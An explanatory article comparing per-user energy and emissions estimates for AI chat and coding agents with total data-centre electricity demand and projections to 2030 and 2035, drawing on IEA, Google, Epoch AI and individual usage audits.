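# Per-user footprint or total demand: how to judge the environmental cost of AI, and the rebound effect in computing

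## What do the two ways of judging AI's environmental cost measure?

The environmental cost of artificial intelligence (AI) consists mostly of the electricity used to train and run AI models, the greenhouse gases emitted in generating it, the water evaporated to cool the computers, and the mining and manufacturing behind the hardware. Researchers measure this cost on two scales, per request and in total. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated that a large chatbot model uses a median of 0.31 watt-hours to answer an ordinary text request, enough to power a 10-watt light bulb for just under two minutes. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the world's data centres, the buildings that house the computers, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in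 2025, about half of what Japan uses.

People cite AI's small per-user footprint to argue that it is harmless and its large total demand to argue that it is a serious problem. Both figures are roughly right, but they measure different things, and whether either is sufficient depends on what someone is trying to decide.

### Units and terms

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 Wh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used a little over 1.5% of that total.

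A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that run online services. Operators usually give its size in megawatts (MW), a unit of power. Traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 MW, while the International Energy Agency notes that large AI centres can exceed 100 MW, using as much electricity as 100,000 households. A 100 MW site running at full power all year would use about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh). Besides AI, data centres run streaming, online banking and most of the rest of the internet. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, roughly a third of what data centres used.

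AI systems use energy during experiments, training and inference. Developers first experiment with many designs, then train a model by having it learn patterns from a large body of data. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Training happens in bursts, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model. According to figures cited in *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026), experiments took about 10% of the power Facebook used for AI in 2022, training 20% and inference 70%. Those shares cover recommendation systems as well as chatbots, and they vary a lot between applications.

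Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. A typical book has about 100,000 tokens. A model can process all the tokens of a request in parallel, but it has to produce its answer one token at a time, so the length of the answer largely determines how much energy the request uses. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies counting the emissions from the AI services they buy, assigns 0.32 Wh to every thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh to every thousand output tokens.

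An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, calling a model repeatedly for a single human instruction. Each instruction requires more computing than a chat message, and the IEA points out that agents can keep working when nobody is waiting for a reply. Their use is therefore not limited, as chat is, by how many messages a person can type and read in a day.

The emissions from using electricity depend on its carbon intensity, which is the mass of greenhouse gases emitted per unit generated, usually in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) per kWh. Carbon intensity can matter more than the amount of electricity used. Rottenberg and colleagues compare the training of two models of almost the same size, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the research model BLOOM. BLOOM used about a third as much electricity as GPT-3 but caused only about a twentieth of the emissions, because its grid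 had a carbon intensity of 57 g/kWh, compared with 429 g/kWh for GPT-3's.

A company can also calculate the carbon intensity of its electricity in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the mix of power stations on the local grid, while market-based accounting credits the company for the clean energy it has bought. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that Google's average for 2024 was 345 g/kWh by location and 94 g/kWh by market. Google uses the market-based method for its published emissions per prompt. With the location-based method, emissions from the same prompt's electricity would be almost four times as high.

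### How the two scales connect

An identity, an equation that holds by definition, links a single request to the total:

> total emissions = users × uses per user × energy per use × carbon intensity + emissions from training, research and idle capacity

The per-user footprint is the energy or emissions assigned to one person's use over some period, so its calculation leaves out the number of users. Aggregate demand is the total energy used by everyone's AI. Its calculation includes every factor except carbon intensity, and adds the energy for training, research and idle machines.

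The identity is easy to misapply because energy per use has to be the mean, and the best-known estimates are medians. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for Google's chatbot because a small share of very energy-intensive prompts pulls the mean away from typical use. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts underestimates the total because it misses the energy-intensive ones, which may account for much of the electricity.

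Adding idle capacity in the last term would count it twice, because Elsworth and colleagues already include idle machines in their figure per prompt. They leave training out. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on AI's carbon footprint, describes the usual way to include it, which is to divide the emissions from training by the number of requests the model will answer in its lifetime. The result depends heavily on that number. Training xAI's model Grok 4 reportedly took 0.31 TWh, a figure that Ritchie cites. Spread over a trillion requests, that is 0.31 Wh each, as much as a typical chat answer uses, while over ten trillion it is 0.03 Wh. More use makes each request's share smaller without reducing the total energy used for training. This average also differs from the marginal effect, the change in the total that one additional request causes, because another request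 to a finished model doesn't change the energy already used to train it.

An invented example shows how the two scales can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in its first year, who each send ten requests a day at 0.3 Wh per request. In the second year, engineers cut the energy per request to 0.1 Wh, but the service has three million users who each send twenty requests a day. The last column shows the same second year, except that one request in fifty is a job for an agent and uses 10 Wh. Carbon intensity stays at 400 g/kWh throughout, and the example ignores training.

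| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 10 million | 60 million | 60 million |
| Median energy per request | 0.3 Wh | 0.1 Wh | 0.1 Wh |
| Mean energy per request | 0.3 Wh | 0.1 Wh | 0.3 Wh |
| Electricity per user per day | 3 Wh | 2 Wh | 6 Wh |
| Total electricity per day | 3,000 kWh | 6,000 kWh | 17,900 kWh |
| Total emissions per day | 1.2 tonnes | 2.4 tonnes | 7.2 tonnes |

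Between the first column and the second, energy per request falls by two thirds and each user's footprint falls by one third, but total energy use doubles. Without the efficiency gain, the same sixty million requests would have taken 18,000 kWh, three times as much. Adding the agents nearly triples the total but doesn't change the energy used by the median request, so a company that published only the median would report no change.

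The example does not show that greater efficiency brought in the extra users. Economists call that causal link a rebound effect, and it needs separate evidence. But the overall pattern resembles the real one. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. It traces AI's energy demand to three fast-moving trends: better efficiency, wider uptake, and new capabilities that open up much heavier uses. In the identity, wider uptake raises the number of users and of uses, while efficiency lowers energy per use and heavier uses raise it.

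### Which decision the figure is for

A lot of the disagreement about AI's footprint comes from people having different decisions in mind. Someone wondering whether to use a chatbot, or whether to feel guilty about having used one, needs to know what difference that use makes and how it compares with driving, heating or eating. Knowing the size of the world's data centres helps little with this, just as knowing how much fuel the world's cars burn won't tell anyone whether to drive to the shops.

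The way to judge a company or a service is by its energy or emissions per comparable task. Elsworth and colleagues want providers to agree on what this measure includes, so that buyers can compare models and engineers have a reason to improve them. They report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. A business that buys AI services can calculate the emissions from its own use by multiplying its tokens by standard factors. Neither calculation shows whether a provider's total emissions are rising. Google's rose 54% between 2019 and 2024, according to figures that Rottenberg and colleagues collected, but these cover the whole company, and most of the period came before the 33-fold improvement.

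A planning authority deciding on a new data centre faces a different problem, because the environmental damage depends heavily on the site. *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, contrasts a centre with clean power and plentiful water, which does almost no damage, with xAI's gas-powered site in Memphis, which does damage both locally and globally. The demand on the grid also varies by place. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity but 20 to 30% in some of the places where they cluster, according to the IEA. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked for 16 gigawatts of connections, more than the province's peak demand. The authority also needs to judge what would happen if it refused, since the developer might give up or might build the same thing on a dirtier grid.

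Whether the sector as a whole threatens climate goals depends on its total electricity demand, how fast that demand grows, and what kind of power stations supply it. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity, and that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. How much that 2% matters depends partly on what happens to emissions in other sectors, and on whether AI reduces or increases energy use elsewhere in the economy.

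A figure that is useful for one of these decisions can mislead when applied to another. A footprint of a third of a watt-hour doesn't address a Memphis family's concerns about gas turbines near their home, and total demand of 485 TWh is a poor reason to criticize someone for having a chatbot draft an email.

### The case for each view

The per-user view compares the impact of a person's AI use with that of everything else the person does. Its reasoning is that people have limited time and willpower for environmental choices and should use them where they make the most difference. Ostrovsky estimates that a message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, even including a share of the energy used to develop the model, so a household would need to send more than 400 a day to add 1% to its energy use. Transformer calls the individual's share "a rounding error". On this view, any product with a billion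 users will have a large total, which should be compared with what those same people use for everything else. Giving up chatbots for the climate is then a real sacrifice for almost no benefit, and people who do it may feel entitled to skip a change that would have mattered. Heavy AI use can still be significant on this view. Ritchie calculates that a person who runs agents for six hours a day might use 2.4 kWh, about 7% of an average American's electricity, and says this is no longer negligible.

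Defenders of the aggregate view argue that warming depends on total emissions, regardless of the size of each contribution. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, calls describing inference as negligible per query "misleading at scale". *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, similarly says that the effects of billions of daily queries add up quickly. Oviedo and colleagues, who produced some of the low figures, agree up to a point. They warn against reading energy per query in isolation, because long answers and agents can take a disproportionate share of the total. Counting one person's prompts also misses most of what drives construction. The largest technology companies spent more than 400 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025, according to the IEA, and they are now choosing sites and power supplies for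 demand that they expect but that does not yet exist. Some are installing gas turbines, which will burn fuel for years whether or not a given person uses a chatbot. And since a climate target limits total emissions, growth in one sector leaves less room for the others, even if each user adds almost nothing.

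## How much energy does one person's use of AI take?

Someone who sends a chatbot ten short messages a day uses about 1 kWh of data-centre electricity a year. Someone who runs coding agents through most of the working week can use several hundred kWh, or more than a thousand. The chat figure is fairly reliable because several groups have reached similar estimates using different methods. The agent figure combines exact token counts with a rough guess at the energy used per token.

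### Chat messages

Google's estimate is the best documented. Elsworth and colleagues measured the electricity used by the machines behind Gemini, Google's chatbot, in May 2025 and arrived at 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt. Specialised AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Machines kept idle in case traffic surges accounted for 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion for another 0.02 Wh. The measurement covers only the data centre, so it omits the internet connection and the user's phone or laptop. It also omits training. Counting only the AI chips, in Google's most efficient data centres, lowers the estimate to 0.10 Wh.

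Elsworth and colleagues derived Google's median from model averages rather than from the energy use of individual prompts. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each model that serves Gemini, ranked the models, and took the average for whichever model answered the middle prompt. If one model answers most prompts, the published median is that model's mean. The paper gives no token count for the median prompt, and Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper never precisely defines a prompt.

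Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. He gave no method, so outsiders can't tell whether the figure covers idle machines and cooling, or whether "average" means the mean. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft calculated a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Mytton explains in *Energy use of AI inference* that they did not meter the energy directly but calculated it from the power that servers draw and the number of tokens the servers produce under realistic loads.

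Much higher figures still circulate. The best known, 3 Wh per ChatGPT question, matches Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate for an early ChatGPT model on older chips. Some laboratory measurements were similarly high because researchers ran one request at a time. Commercial servers process many requests together, which uses less energy per request. Oviedo and colleagues find that estimates that ignore such efficiencies are 4 to 20 times too high.

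The Google and OpenAI figures are also out of date, because both companies have replaced the models they describe. Google calls its figure a point-in-time analysis and warns that energy per prompt will change with new models and new habits. Neither company has published a newer figure that would settle how much energy a prompt takes now. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, reviewed providers' disclosures and found that, as of October 2026, no major provider published its energy per token. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document their models' energy consumption, but they have to give that documentation to regulators, not to customers.

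The most recent estimate, from Ostrovsky in July 2026, is 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot. This is probably higher than the 2025 figures partly because it includes a share of the energy used in development. Over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky, and these do little reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text first, use far more energy. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, published by the climate-software company Watershed, cites benchmark tests in which reasoning raised energy use about 30-fold on average.

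### Two carbon figures for the same prompt

Google reports emissions of 0.03 g of CO2e for the median prompt. Electricity accounts for 0.023 g, calculated with the market-based method, and other sources, mainly hardware manufacturing, account for 0.010 g. Location-based accounting would bring the total to about 0.09 g.

Market-based accounting gives companies a reason to buy clean power, but it can also make a data centre on a coal-heavy grid look almost clean. A location-based figure doesn't change when a company pays for a new wind farm somewhere else. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends reporting both figures. It also recommends that providers disclose how they divide clean power among their products. Otherwise, a company could assign all of it to one product and report almost no emissions for that product without buying more clean power.

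The framework's optional third figure, the long-run marginal rate, is meant to measure the emissions caused by AI's growth, which the other two figures do not. It is the emissions intensity of the power stations that are built, or not built, because demand has changed. In theory, it suits a fast-growing load better than an average over existing plants, but analysts rarely use it and disagree about how to calculate it. Another problem is that standard grid averages leave out on-site gas turbines.

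The choice of method makes little difference for a light user. Ten Gemini prompts a day produce about 0.1 kg of CO2e a year by one method and 0.3 kg by the other. The choice matters much more for people who use agents.

### Why agents use so many tokens

*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) describes how one message to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can easily set off five or ten calls to the model, each longer than the last. The program first sends the model the user's request with about 20,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions. The model replies with a command, such as a search through the user's files. The program runs the command and sends back the result along with everything that came before, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer.

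Every call includes the whole history, so the same text is sent to the model repeatedly. To avoid processing it again each time, providers store the intermediate results and retrieve them for later calls. Tokens handled this way are called cached tokens. Retrieving a cached token takes much less energy than processing a new one, but it still takes some, and a long history also increases the energy needed to generate each output token.

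In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 500 real software problems with each of eight models, four times per problem. On average, a task took 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation with a chatbot about code. When they examined one of the models in detail, cached tokens were the largest category at every stage of the work. They were also the largest part of the bill at every stage, even though providers sell them at a steep discount.

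Most of an agent's tokens are of a kind that takes relatively little energy, so converting a token count into energy requires an assumption about how much those tokens use.

### An eight-week audit

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much energy his own AI use takes and published the results in August 2026 in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He used the logs that Claude Code keeps on the user's computer, which record the number of tokens of each type for every model call. The logs repeat the same counts on several lines, so adding up every line more than doubles the total. Claude, which helped with the analysis, also counted a duplicate set of files at first.

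Over the eight weeks to 25 July, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cached, and only 0.4% were output he could read. He estimates that this took about 170 kWh (range 70 to 330 kWh), or 3 kWh a day. That is around 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's figure for a chat prompt. On the heaviest day, several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis and used 11 kWh. Multiplying his prompts by a published chat figure would have given 0.3 kWh for the whole period.

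The main calculation is simple enough to repeat. It takes Watershed's factors for fresh input and output tokens, 0.32 and 0.96 Wh per thousand, and adds 10% for data-centre overhead. Hausfather then tried three assumptions about cached tokens, that each takes 1%, 10% or 25% of the energy of a fresh input token. Using his rounded token shares, the results come out close to his:

| | Tokens | Cached at 1% | Cached at 10% | Cached at 25% |
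|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 3.07 billion | 11 kWh | 108 kWh | 270 kWh |
| Fresh input | 0.12 billion | 41 kWh | 41 kWh | 41 kWh |
| Output | 0.01 billion | 14 kWh | 14 kWh | 14 kWh |
| Total | 3.2 billion | about 65 kWh | about 160 kWh | about 325 kWh |

Changing only the assumed energy use of a cached token, from 1% to 25% of a fresh token's, raises the total fivefold and increases cached tokens' share of it from a sixth to more than four fifths. Hausfather's central value of 10% comes from Anthropic's prices, which are a tenth as much for cached input as for fresh input. But prices reflect business strategy as well as cost. Llopis-Garcia uses a ratio of one sixth, which would raise the central estimate to about 235 kWh.

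The range of 70 to 330 kWh doesn't fully cover a second weakness. Watershed derived its energy factors from Google's 0.24 Wh by assuming that the median Gemini prompt involves roughly 500 tokens. If the real number were 1,000, both factors and every total in the table would halve. The factors are also the same for every model and conversation length, although processing a long input takes more energy per token than processing a short one. An estimate for Claude processing very long histories therefore depends on a guess about short chats with Gemini.

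Couch's estimate is a useful check because it starts from a different source, an older calculation by Epoch AI. That calculation put a ChatGPT query at 0.3 Wh with a short input, 2.5 Wh with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh with about 75,000 words. Couch combined the last figure with the ratio between Anthropic's input and output prices to get 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens, not far from Watershed's 320. His median session took 41 Wh and used 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's typical session took about 600 Wh and used some ten million. That works out to about 70 Wh per million tokens for Couch and 60 for Hausfather, so the gap between their sessions comes almost entirely from how much they used their agents.

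Couch also checked his result against Anthropic's revenue, which was roughly 10 billion dollars a year at the time. He was using about 75 Wh for each dollar's worth of tokens. If all of Anthropic's customers used the same amount per dollar, inference would draw about 85 MW. Josh You, who made the Epoch AI calculation, had put the real figure at more than 80 MW. The check is loose because subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than the list price implies, but it makes an error of ten times or more look unlikely.

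Hausfather quotes Watershed's range for agents as 50 to 500 Wh for a workflow of 5 to 50 calls to a frontier model. His median session is just above that range, though it involved more than a hundred calls, and Couch's is just below it.

### A year of light and heavy use

The table below scales these estimates up to a year. The light user sends ten messages a day at 0.3 Wh each. The middle column assumes 230 days a year at Couch's daily median of 1.3 kWh. The last column is Hausfather's own projection from his eight weeks. All three use the average carbon intensity of the US grid, 341 g/kWh, and exclude the energy used to develop the models.

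| | Light chat use | Regular agent use | Heavy agent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 1.1 kWh | 300 kWh | 1,100 kWh (400 to 2,200) |
| Share of an average US household's electricity | 0.01% | 3% | 10% |
| Emissions per year | 0.4 kg CO2e | 100 kg CO2e | 370 kg CO2e (150 to 730) |
| Share of an average American's 18-tonne footprint | 0.002% | 0.6% | 2% |

Heavy agent use takes about a thousand times as much electricity as light chat use, but it still causes only about 370 kg of emissions a year. That is about half the emissions of one return flight between San Francisco and New York, or 8% of a typical American petrol car's annual emissions. It would be about 5% of the 7 tonnes that Ritchie gives for the average Briton in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*

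The conclusion about light use holds under much more pessimistic assumptions. Ritchie first calculated the footprint using the old figure of 3 Wh per question and 3 g of CO2 for each, training included. Ten questions a day then came to 11 kg of CO2 a year, 0.16% of a British person's footprint and 0.07% of an American's, and she thought even this was probably ten times too high. If all ten messages a day went to a reasoning model that used 30 times as much energy as an ordinary one, they would use about 33 kWh of electricity a year, less than a ninth of what regular agent use takes.

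Estimates for heavy users are much less certain, and the carbon intensity of the electricity matters most. Hausfather used the national average because Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centres are, and he calculates that largely clean power would cut his emissions by about 90%, to roughly 40 kg. He says he is probably far above the typical user, even among people who work with agents. In Llopis-Garcia's worked example, fifty developers using agentic coding tools account for 2.1 tonnes of CO2e a year with a mid-sized model and 8.3 tonnes with a frontier one, or about 40 to 170 kg each. Couch's annual emissions fall in the middle of that range, and Hausfather's national-average estimate is well above it. In another of Llopis-Garcia's examples, a 200-person firm with light use accounts for 8.5 kg in total, or about 40 g per person.

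Including model development would raise all these numbers, but one heavy user's share depends on the accounting. Watershed suggests 0.1 kg of CO2e per million tokens for training, assuming that training a model emits 10,000 tonnes and that the model processes 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Applying this rate to every token in Hausfather's logs adds 320 kg in eight weeks, over five times the emissions from the electricity. Leaving out the cached tokens reduces the addition to 13 kg. The larger number can't be right, because fewer than 5,000 people using AI at Hausfather's rate would reach the model's assumed lifetime total of tokens in a year. Llopis-Garcia estimates that counting all model development, including failed experiments, would raise the footprint to between 1.5 and 2.9 times his standard figure. Applying that range to Hausfather's use would give between half a tonne and a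 little over one tonne a year.

An individual's AI use takes little water compared with their everyday use. Google estimates that the median prompt uses 0.26 mL, which puts the light user's total at about one litre a year. That estimate counts only the fresh water that evaporates in cooling its data centres. The French company Mistral reported 45 mL for a 400-token answer, or about 160 litres a year for the light user, but its life-cycle assessment also covers the supply chain. At Google's average of 1.15 litres per kWh, heavy agent use would evaporate around 1,200 litres a year. The average American uses 1,600 litres of water a day, according to a figure Couch quotes.

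### Why "per prompt" is a poor unit

The best-known estimates are all per prompt, and the climate writer Ketan Joshi thinks this suits the companies that publish them. In *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, he objects that Google reported only a median when it clearly had the data to give the mean and the range, and that it left out images and video, which can take far more energy than text. He also suspects that many requests are made without anyone really choosing to make them, as when a search engine writes an AI summary that the user didn't ask for.

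Joshi is right that the missing mean matters. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that total energy use could more than double if 10% of requests were long reasoning queries. That would raise the mean but hardly change the median.

A mean per prompt would still be a poor guide for anyone who uses agents, because a prompt no longer involves a fixed amount of work. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips. His prompts each set off an average of twelve model calls, and each call processed about 230,000 tokens, compared with an average of 25,000 per call in Couch's median session.

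Users can't predict the amount from the task either. Bai and colleagues found that when the same agent worked on the same problem several times, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times. Experts' ratings of how long a problem would take a human programmer were only weakly related to how many tokens the agent used. The models were little better at predicting their own token use, and all of them underestimated it.

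Tokens are a better unit, and companies already have the counts because providers bill by the token. But a plain total is misleading because an output token takes 30 times the energy of a cached one, under Watershed's factors and Hausfather's central assumption. Llopis-Garcia therefore converts all tokens into output-token equivalents, counting a fresh input token as 0.30 and a cached one as 0.05. By this method, Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens are equivalent to about 200 million output tokens.

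For a single person, kWh per day or per year is the simplest measure because it can be compared directly with the energy use of a fridge or a car. For comparing models, energy per completed task would be better because it would also count failed attempts, which can use a lot of energy. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the models generally used more tokens on the hundred problems that none of them solved than on the ones they all solved. Much of the extra token use in the most token-heavy runs came from repeatedly opening and editing the same files.

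## How large is the total, and why do chat prompts not add up to it?

The chat messages people type probably account for less than 1% of the electricity that the world's data centres use. Conventional data centres, which mostly do ordinary computing, use about two thirds of the total. Most of the remaining third goes to AI work that is heavier than chat, such as training, agents and video, but companies don't publish enough data to show how much each uses.

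### Counting servers instead of prompts

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA press release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use rose 50% at AI-focused sites, which have large numbers of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* projects that these sites will use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, just under a third of the 485 TWh used by all data centres.

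The IEA estimates these totals with a model that starts from industry data on how many servers manufacturers have shipped to data centres and how many they expect to ship over the next five years. Accelerators matter most because they draw so much power. The model doesn't use the number of prompts, so an error in the published energy per prompt wouldn't change the total. The total also doesn't show what the servers were used for.

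Company reports cover only part of the sector. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of that year's total of 415 TWh, and the IEA had to estimate Amazon's share from its water use. Estimates of the total also differ. The research firm Gartner's figure for 2025 is 447 TWh, 8% below the IEA's, according to IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026).

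### Projections for 2030 and 2035

In its central projection, the Base Case, the IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. They would account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand up to then. Electricity use at conventional sites would also grow, reaching about 485 TWh in 2030, as much as the whole sector used in 2025.

Three other cases use different assumptions. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster, and manufacturers and grid operators clear the bottlenecks that now slow construction. In the Headwinds Case, AI companies struggle to earn money from their products, investment falls, and local constraints delay projects. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI is the same as in the Base Case, but models are smaller and efficiency improves further. The IEA considers the Base Case sound to 2030 and thinks demand could be higher after that.

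The IEA's Base Case doesn't treat developers' plans as a forecast. In Texas, large electricity users, mostly data centres, had asked for 63 GW of grid connections by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW, and developers will build only some of these projects. Chip supply is another limit. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the world's production of high-end memory can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, and the Base Case already includes about 20 GW a year by 2030.

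The IEA kept its 2030 outlook in its June slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Other forecasters expect more. Gartner projects over 1,200 TWh in 2030, and BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity. Such forecasts can change quickly. BloombergNEF's estimate of US data-centre demand in 2035 rose from 106 GW to 194 GW in seven months, according to James's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026).

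The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, project that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. They too start from equipment shipments, then model how much electricity each device and its cooling will need. When they varied their assumptions one at a time, those about how hard AI servers work and how much power they draw when idle changed the total most. Raising both brought it to 782 TWh, whereas adding more accelerators brought it to only 664 TWh.

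This estimate is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. According to the IEA, the United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity and about half of the announced additions. Half of the Base Case would be 475 TWh, below the bottom of the Berkeley range. Since both groups count equipment, they presumably differ over how many machines will go to the United States or how heavily they will be used.

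Extending recent trends gives an even higher figure. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade, while the IEA's 465 TWh for AI-focused sites worldwide averages 53 GW.

### Emissions

The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, so they are now around 175 million tonnes. That is less than 1% of the world's CO2 emissions, and AI causes only part of it. Data centres are projected to use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and to cause 2% of electricity-sector emissions in 2035, which implies that their power will be somewhat cleaner than the world average.

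Even so, their emissions would be rising while the world's may already be falling. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA finds that global CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025, as Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article on the climate website Carbon Brief.

A Harvard-led study gives a more direct estimate. The 403 very large American data centres it covered used 82 TWh in a year, 1.8% of US electricity, and caused about 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026). That is about 310 g of CO2 per kWh, slightly below the US average. Ostrovsky suggests instead that data centres' electricity is slightly dirtier than the US grid's, because new sites rely on gas. Either way, the difference is small, and emissions depend mainly on how much electricity the data centres use.

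### Ten billion prompts a day

To estimate how much chat could contribute to the total, the IEA assumes that people send 10 billion prompts a day. That is about the number of daily internet searches worldwide, and four times the 2.5 billion prompts a day that ChatGPT reportedly received in mid-2025. The IEA also assumes that each prompt uses 1 Wh, about three times the published estimates for an ordinary chat message, to allow for some reasoning and image generation.

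> 10 billion prompts × 1 Wh × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year

The electricity used by the ten billion prompts equals about 0.75% of what all data centres used in 2025, and about 2.4% of the roughly 150 TWh used by AI-focused data centres alone.

The 1 Wh figure is only a round number, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If all ten billion daily prompts went to reasoning models that used 30 times as much energy as an ordinary 0.3 Wh reply, they would use 33 TWh a year, still less than a quarter of what AI-focused sites used.

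Answering the IEA's ten billion prompts would take about 420 MW of continuous power. The first phase of a data centre that Meta is building will have a capacity of 1.7 GW, according to Ostrovsky, and the leading AI companies are each trying to secure tens of gigawatts. The IEA concludes that most of the planned capacity must be for other work.

The table shows how much of each of several other activities would use the same 3.65 TWh. The figures for agent users are the earlier annual estimates for regular and heavy use. The video figure assumes that a video takes a thousand times the energy of a short text reply, which is within the IEA's range of hundreds to thousands of times.

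| Activity | Amount that uses 3.65 TWh a year |
|---|---|
| Chat prompts at 1 Wh each | 10 billion a day |
| Generated videos at 300 Wh each | 33 million a day |
| Regular agent use at 300 kWh a year | 12 million people |
| Heavy agent use at 1,100 kWh a year | 3.3 million people |
| Training runs the size of Grok 4's | 12 a year |

ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users. If just over 1% of them regularly used agents, those agents would use as much electricity as ten billion chat prompts a day.

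### What uses the rest

Conventional computing is the largest part. *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?* (Gilbert, 2025) lists apps, databases, email, video streaming and cloud storage among the things that used far more of data centres' energy than AI did. It put AI's share at 14% in May 2025, which is lower than more recent estimates. Gartner expects servers designed for AI to take 31% of data centres' power in 2026 and to overtake conventional servers in 2027. In the IEA's Base Case, AI-focused sites still use slightly less than half of data centres' electricity in 2030. These projections aren't fully comparable, because Gartner counts servers while the IEA counts whole sites, and a conventional site can also run some AI.

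Gilbert estimates that individuals' use of language models might be as little as 3% of all AI use. Most of the rest is systems that organisations run in the background to recommend videos, target advertisements, personalise services or analyse data. If the 3% also applied to energy, which Gilbert doesn't claim, individuals' use of language models would have taken about 0.4% of data centres' electricity. That is close to the IEA's result, but the 3% is a rough figure from before coding agents became common, so the match is weak evidence.

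Training and research take an unknown share. The IEA says that AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to inference but gives no percentages. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs make up less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development, according to Ostrovsky. If the ratio was similar for energy at xAI, then developing Grok 4 took more than 1.2 TWh, including the 0.31 TWh reportedly used to train it. This total is a third of what the ten billion daily prompts would use in a year.

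Agents, video generation and business use are probably growing fastest, but the evidence is indirect. According to the IEA, the major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two thirds. That fits a shift towards heavier, paid use, but it doesn't show how much electricity was used.

Some of the electricity doesn't go into computing. Cooling and power conversion take between a tenth and a sixth of the electricity in the most efficient large data centres, and between a third and two fifths in older ones, going by the IEA's efficiency ratios. Servers also draw power while they wait for work, as the Berkeley estimates show. Sites rarely run at full capacity. Gartner's figures for 2025 are 104 GW of power demand and 447 TWh of electricity, an average of 51 GW. If 104 GW is the most that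 data centres could draw, they used about half of it on average, and multiplying announced gigawatts by the hours in a year would give about twice the actual electricity use.

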